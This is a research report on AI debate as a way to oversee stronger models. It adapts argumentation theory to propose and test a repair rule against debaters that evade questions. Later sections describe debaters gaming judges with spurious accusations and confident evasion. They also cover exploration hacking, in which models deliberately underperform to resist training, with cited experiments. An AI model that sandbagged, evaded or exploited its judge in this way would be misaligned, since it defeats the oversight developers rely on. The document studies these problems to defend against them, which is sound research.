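Her critics agree that these interruptions deserve a rebuke, but they object when the rebuke replaces an explanation. Shouting at someone doesn't show him why he is wrong. If he sincerely thought he was correcting an overgeneralisation, he will take the rebuke as abuse, and only people who already agreed with the speaker will understand it. The critics would first explain the mistake, briefly if it is a familiar one, and only then express anger.

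This objection seems right when the parties have to convince a third person. A demand signals confidence only if bluffing would hurt the person making it, and an opponent who doesn't mind being resented can demand silence as loudly as a confident one. If Alice shouts that Bob must stop asking about deaths, a judge can't tell from that whether his question was proper.

### Matching the response to the foul

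Not every foul calls for a formal charge. Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser discuss how to respond to fouls in *Countering fallacious moves* (2007) and *How should one respond to fallacious moves?* (2009). The later essay adjusts the response to the damage and rejects the strict view of some formal models, in which a player who makes an inadmissible move immediately loses the game. According to the essay, continuing is pointless only when the foul is a sign that the offender has given up on being reasonable, not when it is an isolated lapse.

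| Effect on the discussion | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None that matters | A slip of the tongue, or an obvious joke | Correct it or ignore it |
| It hinders the discussion | A personal attack in place of an answer | Suggest a repair, then insist on one |
| It ends any reasonable discussion | The offender rejects the principle of being reasonable | Stop |

A joke can still harm a debate by letting a speaker avoid defending a claim. In 1970 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, rejected a request to send a government plane to Biafra, saying that it would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. Hees, a member of parliament known for his drinking, replied that he had bought the plane for the government and knew it could make the flight with the proper stops. Trudeau said it would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. This made it almost impossible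 for Hees to press his objection. Under the graded approach, Hees should have insisted on a repair, perhaps by saying, "Whatever you think of my drinking, can the plane get there with stops or not?"

Innocenti reports that van Eemeren and Houtlosser let the injured party suggest or insist on a repair only in ways that respect the rules of critical discussion. They also object that Krabbe's fine does not solve needless delay in any theoretically motivated way. Their own remedy has a gap too, since an opponent can ignore both the suggestion and the insistence.

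### Answering unfair play with unfair play

Choosing a response is harder when one party is unfair all the time. Krabbe and van Laar, whose test of fairness Castro Amenábar borrowed, studied this problem in the controversy over earthquakes caused by gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen. They asked whether people can use reason to defend themselves against a party that systematically refuses to take others seriously, or that resorts to threats and blackmail, and whether they should respond in kind.

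The gas dispute had begun decades earlier, in 1986, when a magnitude 2.8 earthquake occurred near a small gas field at Assen, south of the main Groningen field. The gas company, NAM, acknowledged "vibrations" but denied that gas extraction had anything to do with them. It also stressed that nobody could establish where the shocks came from, mainly because nobody was monitoring them. Claiming ignorance carries less weight if the party claiming it could have collected the missing data. In 2013, after a magnitude 3.6 earthquake at Huizinge, gas extraction rose, and a regional newspaper ran an article headlined "NAM Simply Doesn't Answer".

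Van Laar and Krabbe studied a controversy over gas extraction and concluded that a fair strategy can sometimes make a controversy harder to resolve, and that an unfair one can sometimes help resolve it. A debater who uses an unfair move as a sanction aims to stop the opponent from benefiting from unfair play, so that the opponent returns to fair play. The sanction adds nothing to the case for or against gas extraction. Since the conclusion comes from a single controversy, it shows that such a sanction may be useful but not how often.

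Sanctions can also start a feud. As a rough illustration, suppose an unfair move gains one point and a sanction takes 1.5 points from the offender. Sanctions cancel the average gain only if they follow at least two thirds of unfair moves. Suppose also that one party wrongly thinks it has seen a foul and retaliates, and that each side then retaliates against every later unfair move with probability 2/3. The mistake leads to two more unfair moves on average (2/3 ÷ 1/3). If both sides always retaliate, the feud never ends. An outsider who can identify the original foul would reduce this danger. Van Laar and Krabbe stress that people whose opinions carry little weight especially need a society where many people can judge whether a strategy is fair.

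### Finding the move that went wrong

A judge can identify the foul without reviewing the whole argument. In *Profiles of dialogue*, Walton compares a short sequence of moves in a real argument with the sequence the rules call for. To do this, an analyst keeps a "commitment store" for each party, a list of the statements that party has gone on record as accepting. The example below shows a common way of avoiding a challenge.

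| Turn | What the parties said | What the rules call for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: "The drug lowers mortality." | A claim, which enters her commitment store |
| 2 | Bob: "Why do you think so?" | A challenge to that claim |
| 3 | Alice: "Why do you think it doesn't?" | A reason for her claim, or its withdrawal |
| 4 | Bob: "Why do you think it does?" | Criticism of her reason |

The sequences diverge at turn 3. Bob has expressed doubt but has not claimed that the drug fails to lower mortality, so that claim is not in his commitment store. Alice has attributed it to him anyway and shifted the burden of proof. If she may answer his "why" with another "why", he may do the same, and they will never reach an argument. At turn 4, Bob is only asking her to make the move she skipped, though his question may look as repetitive as hers.

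A profile can also show that the questioner is at fault. Suppose Bob asks, "Have you stopped hiding the deaths?" and Alice refuses to answer. The question assumes that she was hiding deaths, which she has never accepted, so her refusal looks like stonewalling only when viewed in isolation. Bob should first have asked whether she had left any deaths out and, if so, whether she had done so deliberately. Walton's method checks for missing preliminary questions like these.

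The record should contain only what a party has clearly accepted. In *Strategic conversation*, Asher and Lascarides (2013) study conversations in which the speakers' motives conflict, as in courtroom cross-examination. They call an implied meaning safe if others can reliably treat it as a matter of public record. Alice's remark that patients "improved a great deal" may suggest that fewer of them died, but she could later deny having meant that. Bob should ask her to say it outright before he holds her to it.

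### The case for stonewalling

So far, refusing to cooperate has counted as a fault unless the other party provoked it. In *More on non-cooperation in dialogue logic*, Woods and Gabbay (2001) reject this presumption. They argue that people have to cooperate enough to hold a dialogue at all, but may have legitimate reasons not to cooperate beyond that. They mock the opposite view as the "Goody Two-Shoes Model" of argument and deny that stonewalling dialogues are necessarily worse than friendly ones.

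They examine two types of dialogue, MindClosed and NoEngage. The names suggest that in the first a party will not change its mind, and that in the second it will not engage with what the other side says. Their five examples are hostile police interrogation, cross-examination in court, complaint handling in a department store, science as the philosopher Imre Lakatos described it, and Gödel's first incompleteness proof.

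Lakatos's account of science is the strongest case for a closed mind. He thought scientists protect the central assumptions of a research programme from refutation and revise secondary assumptions when a prediction fails. If they gave up a promising theory at the first contrary result, they might abandon a true one. Their persistence can therefore help the search for truth, provided they keep making new predictions and rivals are free to pursue other theories.

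A refusal can be legitimate for the person who makes it and still leave the question unanswered. A store clerk who answers every complaint by repeating the refund policy may be doing exactly what the employer wants, and limiting refunds is a legitimate aim. But talking to the clerk is a poor way to find out whether the customer's toaster was faulty when it was sold. Courts and sciences can tolerate stonewalling partly because they have other sources of evidence, and because someone other than the stonewaller draws the conclusion.

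### When a refusal is justified

A debater who only expresses doubt has no duty to answer, because the other side has to prove its case. Suspects in many legal systems may stay silent under police questioning for the same reason. If Alice asks Bob what the drug does if it doesn't lower mortality, he can decline to offer a theory, since he never claimed to have one. If he makes a claim of his own, he may still refuse to discuss it, but then nobody has to accept it, just as nobody has to accept an alibi that a suspect won't discuss.

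A debater may refuse to answer a loaded question as asked, but silence is a bad way to refuse. Suppose Bob asks Alice whether she has stopped hiding deaths. If she says nothing, a judge cannot tell her refusal from evasion. She could instead say, "I have hidden nothing. The report does not count deaths separately." This answer rejects the false assumption and gives the information Bob could fairly have asked for.

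Questions outside the dispute are harder to identify. Aristotle complained that people had learned to ask what a question had to do with the original issue, which made it harder to lead them into a contradiction. They were right to ask, but a relevant question may not seem relevant at first. Bob might ask how many patients dropped out of the trial. This may seem unrelated to deaths until he explains that the sickest patients may have left the drug group and died later, uncounted. Alice may ask him to explain the connection, but once he has, she should answer. In court, a lawyer in Bob's position can ask for a little time to show where the questions are leading, and the judge decides whether to allow it.

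Woods and Gabbay are therefore right that refusing to answer is not always a fault, but their examples do not support a general right to stonewall, because the duty to answer depends on the dialogue's purpose. The table applies this idea to five of Walton and Krabbe's six types of dialogue. The duties it lists are inferences from each type's purpose and do not come from a published code.

| Type of dialogue | Purpose | Duty to answer | What a party may withhold |
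|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | To resolve a conflict of opinion by testing arguments | Each party must defend the claims it has made | A defence of claims it never made |
| Inquiry | To establish what the evidence proves | Each party must share relevant evidence, even if it is unfavourable | Irrelevant material |
| Information-seeking | To pass on what one party knows | A party that has agreed to act as a source must answer within that role | Confidential or private information |
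| Negotiation | To reach a deal | Each party must be clear about its offers | The worst terms it would accept |
| Eristic dialogue | To defeat the other party | None beyond what keeps the quarrel going | Almost anything |

An AI debate is meant to help a judge reach a correct verdict, although it has the form of a persuasion dialogue and the debaters may treat it as an eristic one. A debater that stonewalls by keeping a closed mind about its assigned answer need not mislead the judge, who knows that the assignment requires this. Refusing to engage with questions about the claims it makes in support of that answer is more harmful, because it withholds what the judge needs to assess them.

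## How would a repair rule work between two AI debaters?

When a debater won't answer questions about its own claims, the opponent can complain and the judge can believe the debater less, but neither provides the missing answer. A repair rule would specify what happens next. Castro Amenábar's supernorm provides a general standard for such rules. Under this standard, a move in a bad setting is judged by whether it helps restore normal discussion or, if that is impossible, compensates for what is wrong.

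No published protocol for AI debate appears to use the supernorm. *R-Debater* (2025) cites van Eemeren and Grootendorst, but it describes a system for generating debate speeches, not for supervising stronger models. The procedure below is therefore this report's own proposal. It applies the supernorm to AI debate and borrows details from existing protocols, and nobody has tested the combination.

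Several protocols already contain pieces that a repair rule could use. Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to address every major opposing argument, counted dropped arguments as conceded, and discounted final-speech replies to early arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the AI judge asks each debater follow-up questions by name and asks them to clarify ambiguous statements. *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023) uses separate AI moderators. One keeps the discussion on topic, another watches for endless exchanges of pleasantries, and a master moderator decides whether to continue.

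### Is an AI debate suboptimal or hopeless?

The supernorm applies to suboptimal settings, but Castro Amenábar considers it useless in hopeless ones, where the parties have no interest in persuading each other or nothing could make a resolution possible. A debate with fixed positions looks hopeless by that definition. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was "the primary objective" and forbade them to abandon their assigned statement. Alice has no reason to persuade Bob, because he could not concede the answer even if she succeeded.

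Alice and Bob both have to persuade the judge, who can change sides and is supposed to want the truth. The debate can therefore be seen as two persuasion dialogues, one between each debater and the judge. These dialogues are suboptimal because the debaters have a stake in the outcome and will not admit that their answer is wrong, and because the judge may be unable to follow their arguments. Even so, a good argument can still change the verdict.

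This stretches Castro Amenábar's definition, in which each party tries to persuade the other, because the judge is not trying to persuade anyone. Castro Amenábar made a similar extension when he counted the trust of Kevin Folta's audience as a success, although the heckler had left. The reply also depends on the judge's accuracy, since an AI judge "wants the truth" only in the sense that its verdicts tend to be accurate. If a debater learns to exploit the judge's errors, the setting moves closer to hopeless.

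The judge should apply the supernorm if it is the only participant without a stake in winning. Castro Amenábar lets a party decide that the setting is defective and relax the ordinary rules in response. A debater trained to win would do so whenever it helped. If Alice wins more often when she insults Bob, and the rules allow insults against an uncooperative opponent, training will teach her to call him uncooperative. She should be able to report a problem, but the judge should decide whether it exists, and the protocol should specify the remedy in advance.

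A weak judge could still make mistakes, so each decision should be as small as possible. "Did this reply name a table?" is easier to answer than "Is Alice arguing in good faith?"

### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose Alice has made a claim, Bob has asked about it, and he thinks she has not answered.

1. Bob marks the question. In at most 50 words, he identifies the question and says which of Alice's claims it bears on. The judge compares her reply with a note, made before reading it, of what the question asked for. If she supplied it, the matter ends. The judge can also mark a question without waiting for Bob.
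2. The judge restates the question narrowly. The new version asks for one thing and assumes nothing that Alice has not accepted.
3. Alice answers, withdraws or narrows her claim, or gives a reason for not answering. She may say that she does not know, that the source lacks the information, that the question has no bearing on her claim, or that it still contains a false assumption. Bob has one turn to dispute the reason.
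4. If she does none of these, the system puts the narrow question to several copies of her, saved just after she made the claim. All their answers go into the transcript.
5. The judge records one of five results: answered, claim narrowed, inability justified, unanswered, or unresolved.
6. The judge draws a limited inference. An unanswered question means that Alice cannot rely on the claim without other support. It also lowers the probability that the claim is true, by an amount that developers have measured for that kind of question. It does not count against her other claims.
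7. The matter closes. Neither debater can mark the same gap again or dispute the ruling, and the next speech must be about the original question.

The judge makes the note in advance because a debater's answers can change what everyone discusses next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) raises this problem for conversations between one person and one model, where the model's answers can steer the person's later questions. If Alice replies to a question about deaths by describing how patients felt, Bob may ask how the trial measured their feelings, and the judge may forget that Alice never mentioned deaths.

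The judge also needs a scale that does not treat every admission of ignorance as a failure. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), a study of courtroom cross-examination, grades each witness reply for relevance and clarity. It gives "I do not know the answer" as an example of a relevant reply and places a refusal at the other end of the scale. The interview classifiers described earlier put the two kinds of reply in the same broad class of non-replies, which would not work here because step 3 treats them differently.

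The "unresolved" result means a debater isn't found evasive when the case is close. Giovannelli and Kent's adjudicator scores the challenger and the defender from 0 to 1 and rules for one of them only if the difference is large enough. With a threshold of 0.2, a charge of evasion that scores 0.7 against a defence of 0.6 stays unresolved. The judge would then draw no inference from Alice's conduct but would still notice if her claim lacked support.

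If there is no penalty for answering late, Alice's best strategy is always to evade first and answer only when the judge insists. The protocol could deduct the length of her second reply from the word limit for her next speech. This penalty is small enough not to seriously harm an honest debater who misunderstood the question.

### The trial report again

Alice claims that a clinical trial report shows that a drug lowers mortality. Bob asks which result shows it. He has read the report too, but only Alice can say which part she relied on. The judge narrows his question to "Which table or sentence, if any, shows fewer deaths on the drug?"

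Suppose Alice refuses to answer, then refuses again after the judge restates the question, and gives no reason. The system then puts the question to ten copies of her, saved just after she made the claim. If eight of them name a table that counts deaths and hospital admissions together, the judge learns what the claim was based on, and Bob can argue that nothing definite about deaths can be concluded from such a table. If all ten refuse, the judge records the question as unanswered, and Alice can no longer use the claim unless she supports it in some other way.

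An evasive reply, such as "Patients on the drug improved a great deal", is handled the same way unless the narrow question changes the debater's mind. That question is harder to evade, because a remark about improvement plainly names no table or sentence. If she now names the combined table, the judge records an answer and the debate continues, with no penalty to her beyond some lost words.

Alice might instead attack Bob by saying, "Anyone who needs to ask has no business discussing clinical trials." She hasn't named a result, so the judge treats her reply as a non-answer and doesn't have to decide whether Bob understands medicine or whether the remark was rude. Bob gets no separate turn to defend himself, which stops the insult from starting a quarrel that uses up the debate. If Alice had attacked a source Bob relied on, the judge would assess her criticism as part of the ordinary argument.

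Alice might answer, "No single result does. The report counts deaths and hospital admissions together." Bob then has one turn to produce a separate count of deaths. If he cannot, the judge records that Alice's inability to cite a single result was justified and draws no conclusion about her honesty, but she still has to narrow her claim to what the combined count supports. If the report does contain a table of deaths, Bob quotes it to show that Alice's statement was false, which is stronger evidence against her than silence would have been.

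This last case works because Bob can check Alice's excuse. Suppose the roles are reversed, and Alice gives an argument with 100 steps and demands that Bob say which step is wrong. He replies that he does not know, and nobody can prove otherwise. The judge should record a justified inability and hold nothing against him, but still has no way to tell whether Alice's argument is sound.

### Which steps need the supernorm?

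Castro Amenábar admits that the line between restoring a setting and compensating for it is not sharp, so the classification below is one reasonable reading. Its last column compares each step with the ordinary rules of critical discussion.

| Step | Restores or compensates | Do the ordinary rules already allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the question | Restores | Yes, Alice has to defend her claims on request |
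| Restate it narrowly | Restores | Yes |
| Allow a reason for not answering | Restores | Yes |
| Question earlier copies | Compensates | Doubtful, since it brings in answers that Alice did not give herself |
| Record the result | Supports both | Yes |
| Draw a limited inference | Compensates | Doubtful, since it treats her conduct as evidence about her claim |
| Close the matter | Restores | No, since it stops a party from questioning a standpoint |

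The first three steps give Alice a fair chance to return to normal argument, and a careful judge could take them without any special theory. The supernorm matters for the steps that an ordinary discussion would not permit. Questioning the copies and drawing an inference compensate for Alice's interest in winning, which the judge cannot change during the debate. Closing the matter restricts Bob, who may have done nothing wrong, so that both debaters return to the original question.

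No step allows a debater to answer one foul with another. Castro Amenábar accepts that a party may sometimes use a counter-fallacy, but the judge in this procedure has a milder remedy, so a debater does not need to retaliate.

### When evasion stops paying

A debater trained to win will evade if evasion wins more often than answering. To illustrate, suppose Alice is defending a false claim and wins 60% of debates when she evades and the judge does not notice, but 20% when she gives a straight answer.

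Under a harsh rule, the judge declares any debater caught evading the loser. If the judge catches a share c of evasions, Alice wins 0.6 × (1 − c) of the debates in which she evades. She wins 0.2 of the debates in which she answers, so answering is better for her when c is above two thirds.

The judge will also punish some straight answers by mistake. If f is the share of straight answers that the judge wrongly treats as evasive, answering wins only 0.2 × (1 − f) of debates. The judge then has to catch more than

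c = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − f) / 0.6

of all evasions.

| Straight answers wrongly punished | Evasions the judge must catch |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 30% | 77% |
| 50% | 83% |

False accusations can greatly reduce an honest debater's chance of winning, even though the required detection rate rises slowly. If straight answers win 80% of debates for the side with the true claim, a 10% rate of false accusations reduces that to 72%. If the rate applies separately to each of five questions, 41% of honest debaters will be falsely accused at least once, and honest debaters overall will win only about 47% of debates.

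Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. False accusations are an exception because, even if they fall on straight answers at random, they can only lower the average reward for answering.

The seven-step procedure avoids an automatic loss, but its milder inference also deters evasion less. Suppose Alice still wins 10% of debates after the judge catches her evading. With no false accusations, the judge must now catch 80% of evasions to remove her advantage from evading, because 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.2. If she still wins 20% after being caught, even perfect detection cannot deter her, because she loses nothing by evading. She could easily keep that 20% chance if the question she evades is about a minor claim and the rest of her case survives.

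Developers could separate the verdict from the penalty. The judge would infer only what the evidence justifies, and developers would then subtract a fixed amount from the training reward for each question recorded as unanswered. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues controlled the length of speeches in a similar way. A debater who exceeded the word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, regardless of the judge's verdict.

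Suppose a win earns one point and a loss subtracts one, and the record of evasion leaves the verdict unchanged. Alice averages −0.6 points if she answers and +0.2 if she evades. A penalty of k points makes answering better if

k × (c − f) > 0.8.

With 70% of evasions caught and 10% of answers wrongly punished, k must be more than 1.33 points. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates, so a program that flagged everything would deter nothing. This penalty is better than an automatic loss because a mistaken accusation lowers an honest debater's reward without turning a correct verdict into a wrong one.

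A fixed penalty in training is less troubling than a fixed penalty on the judge's belief, because it does not determine what the judge takes to be true. It still pushes Alice to give something the judge will accept as an answer, so she may learn to tell precise lies. A precise lie helps Bob only if he can refute it. The calculation therefore shows how to remove the incentive to evade, but not that Alice will answer honestly instead.

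### How debaters could abuse the procedure

A debater could exploit every step of the rule. For example, Bob could ask far more questions than Alice has time to answer. If each question takes him 10 words and each answer takes her 60, ten questions use up 100 of his words and 600 of hers. The incentive to write more can be strong. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained came to write much longer criticisms, and it won on almost all problems because the judge favoured lengthy text.

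The remedy is to limit how many questions each debater can mark, perhaps to two per debate, with a second question about the same gap counting as part of the first. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words kept their game balanced, but the critic could no longer explain some points with enough detail and nuance. A limit of two marked questions has a similar drawback. If Alice evades five times, three evasions go unmarked unless the judge steps in.

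Bob could also accuse Alice of evasion when she has answered the question. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics in 2026, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, even as the solver's accuracy rose. A critic would have at least as much incentive to make false accusations of evasion, because they let it attack a correct answer without finding any fault in it.

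A failed charge therefore has to carry a penalty. Suppose a successful charge raises Bob's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and a rejected one lowers it by 20. He gains on average only if the judge will uphold the charge more than two thirds of the time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a version of doubly-efficient debate with a much harsher penalty, in which a critic who wrongly aborts loses the whole debate. That works when many human judgments can settle the point. It is less certain whether a vague sentence answers a question, so a penalty that severe would deter many justified complaints.

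The fine deters only charges that the judge will reject, which are not always the false ones. If Bob learns that this judge upholds any charge written in a confident tone, the fine will not stop him from making false charges, whatever numbers are chosen. Developers would have to check a sample of rulings against the source and replace or retrain a judge that Bob has learned to fool.

Finally, Alice could use up the debate's turns by disputing the mark, then the restated question, then the ruling. To prevent this, the procedure allows only one dispute, over the reason she gives in step 3. Krabbe thought this kind of fixed limit might work for machines. The limit means that a wrong ruling stands for the rest of the debate, but developers can review rulings afterward and correct the reward, as long as the review does not reopen the debate.

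### Strategies that a debater never tries

These rewards and penalties work only if training finds the better strategy. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model sometimes produces, so if Alice never gives a straight answer during training, she never earns the reward for giving one.

Some training methods have the model write several replies to the same prompt and strengthen those that score above the group's average. If all the replies are equally evasive and earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the reward. If Alice gives a straight answer once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight replies will contain a straight answer.

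A model may explore this little by accident, but in exploration hacking it does so strategically. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a model altering its exploration during training to influence the result. The formal definition requires that the model almost never produces the behaviour developers want on some part of the training data, and that it could produce that behaviour, for example in response to a slightly different prompt. The second condition excludes models that lack the ability, much as evasion differs from an honest "I do not know".

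Either debater might never try a strategy that would earn it more reward. Alice might never admit a weakness, and Bob, who may well be a copy of the same model, might never mark her evasions. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters who don't use good counterarguments because they don't want people to know about those arguments. The judge can also mark questions, which offers some protection if Bob stays silent, but the judge may not know what to ask. Larger penalties do not help, because they change how much reward a strategy would earn, and the model is already giving up reward by not trying it.

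Jang and colleagues tested whether language models can resist training in this way. They made models that withheld an ability, then trained them with rewards for using it. On one set of programming tasks, a model instructed to underperform recovered within 100 training steps, while one fine-tuned to underperform stayed far below its real ability for more than 500. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also found that rewards overcame instructions to misbehave. An experiment that only tells a debater to be evasive may therefore make the problem look easier than it is.

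The models in Jang and colleagues' experiments had been built to resist, so their success does not show that ordinary models resist. Some frontier models did reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they found this information in their surroundings than when it was in their instructions. Jang and colleagues conclude that these models could already work out such plans but were held back by a weak tendency to act on them.

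An AI monitor that saw only final outputs could distinguish between models that were hiding their ability and smaller models that lacked it. This is relevant to telling evasion from honest inability in a debate, although the tasks were programming problems. Training the resistant models to imitate examples of good work also restored the missing ability, usually within about 100 steps. Imitation works because it does not depend on which actions the model tries. For a debater, the examples would be transcripts in which someone answers a damaging question plainly. Jang and colleagues caution that their models reasoned openly about underperforming and that these methods might fail on a stealthier model.

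Buhl and colleagues say that robust guarantees against exploration hacking do not yet exist. One of their candidate checks would fit the repair procedure well. Developers would freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her, including on which questions to mark. If Alice's reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that she had not been holding back a better defence. They add that such guarantees are useful only if the reward is sound. A debater who explores every strategy will find confident evasion if the judge rewards it.

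### An experiment that would test it

The first stage could use debaters without any training. Researchers would collect documents such as trial reports, hide them from the judge, and write questions with known answers. They would prepare two versions of each document, one with the figure that Bob will ask about and one without it, so that they would know whether Alice could have answered.

Next, they would insert a prepared reply at the same point in each debate: a straight answer, a refusal, a vague remark, an attack, a true claim not to know the answer, or a false one. Everything before that point would stay the same.

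*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a set of comparisons to build on. Its conditions include a judge who sees only the problem, a judge who sees only the proposed answer, a single adviser, a debate that stops after the critic's opening, and a full debate. The matched conditions keep the same initial answer. A test of the repair procedure would add two more:

- A full debate in which the judge applies the seven steps.
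- A full debate with equally many extra words and turns, which the debaters can use as they like.

The second of these is essential because, without it, researchers could not tell whether the judge had benefited from the procedure or just from a longer debate. They could also remove one step at a time to see whether questioning earlier copies adds anything once Alice has had a chance to state her reason.

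The main measure would be the accuracy of verdicts. The researchers should also count how many evasions the judge recorded, how often it wrongly penalised debaters who honestly could not answer, and how often each side used the procedure without cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, they would need about 290 independent debates in each condition. For a rise from 70% to 75%, they would need about 1,250. Both people and AI models should serve as judges, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than AI judges.

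This stage might well show no benefit, because a repair procedure acts only after the critic's first message, which supplied most of the benefit in the tests on code and logic described earlier. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports the same pattern but does not conclude that rebuttals are useless in training. It recommends checking whether the judge responds to a criticism by verifying the answer or merely takes the critic's word for it. Researchers could make the same check when Bob marks a question.

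The second stage would train debaters with and without the procedure, because evasion becomes a serious problem only when winning depends on it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a training method that stops a debate at a randomly chosen turn and samples several independent replies from there. The same technique would measure how often a debater evades one particular question and whether that rate falls during training. People who had not helped train the judge would label a sample of the replies, since a debater could learn to write non-answers that the judge no longer detects.

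Some debaters should be fine-tuned to evade before the test begins, so that it covers evasion that rewards may not remove. The procedure would fail if the judge recorded fewer evasions while the human labellers found as many as before. It would also fail if evasion fell but honest debaters lost more often, or if debates with unstructured extra turns produced equally accurate verdicts.
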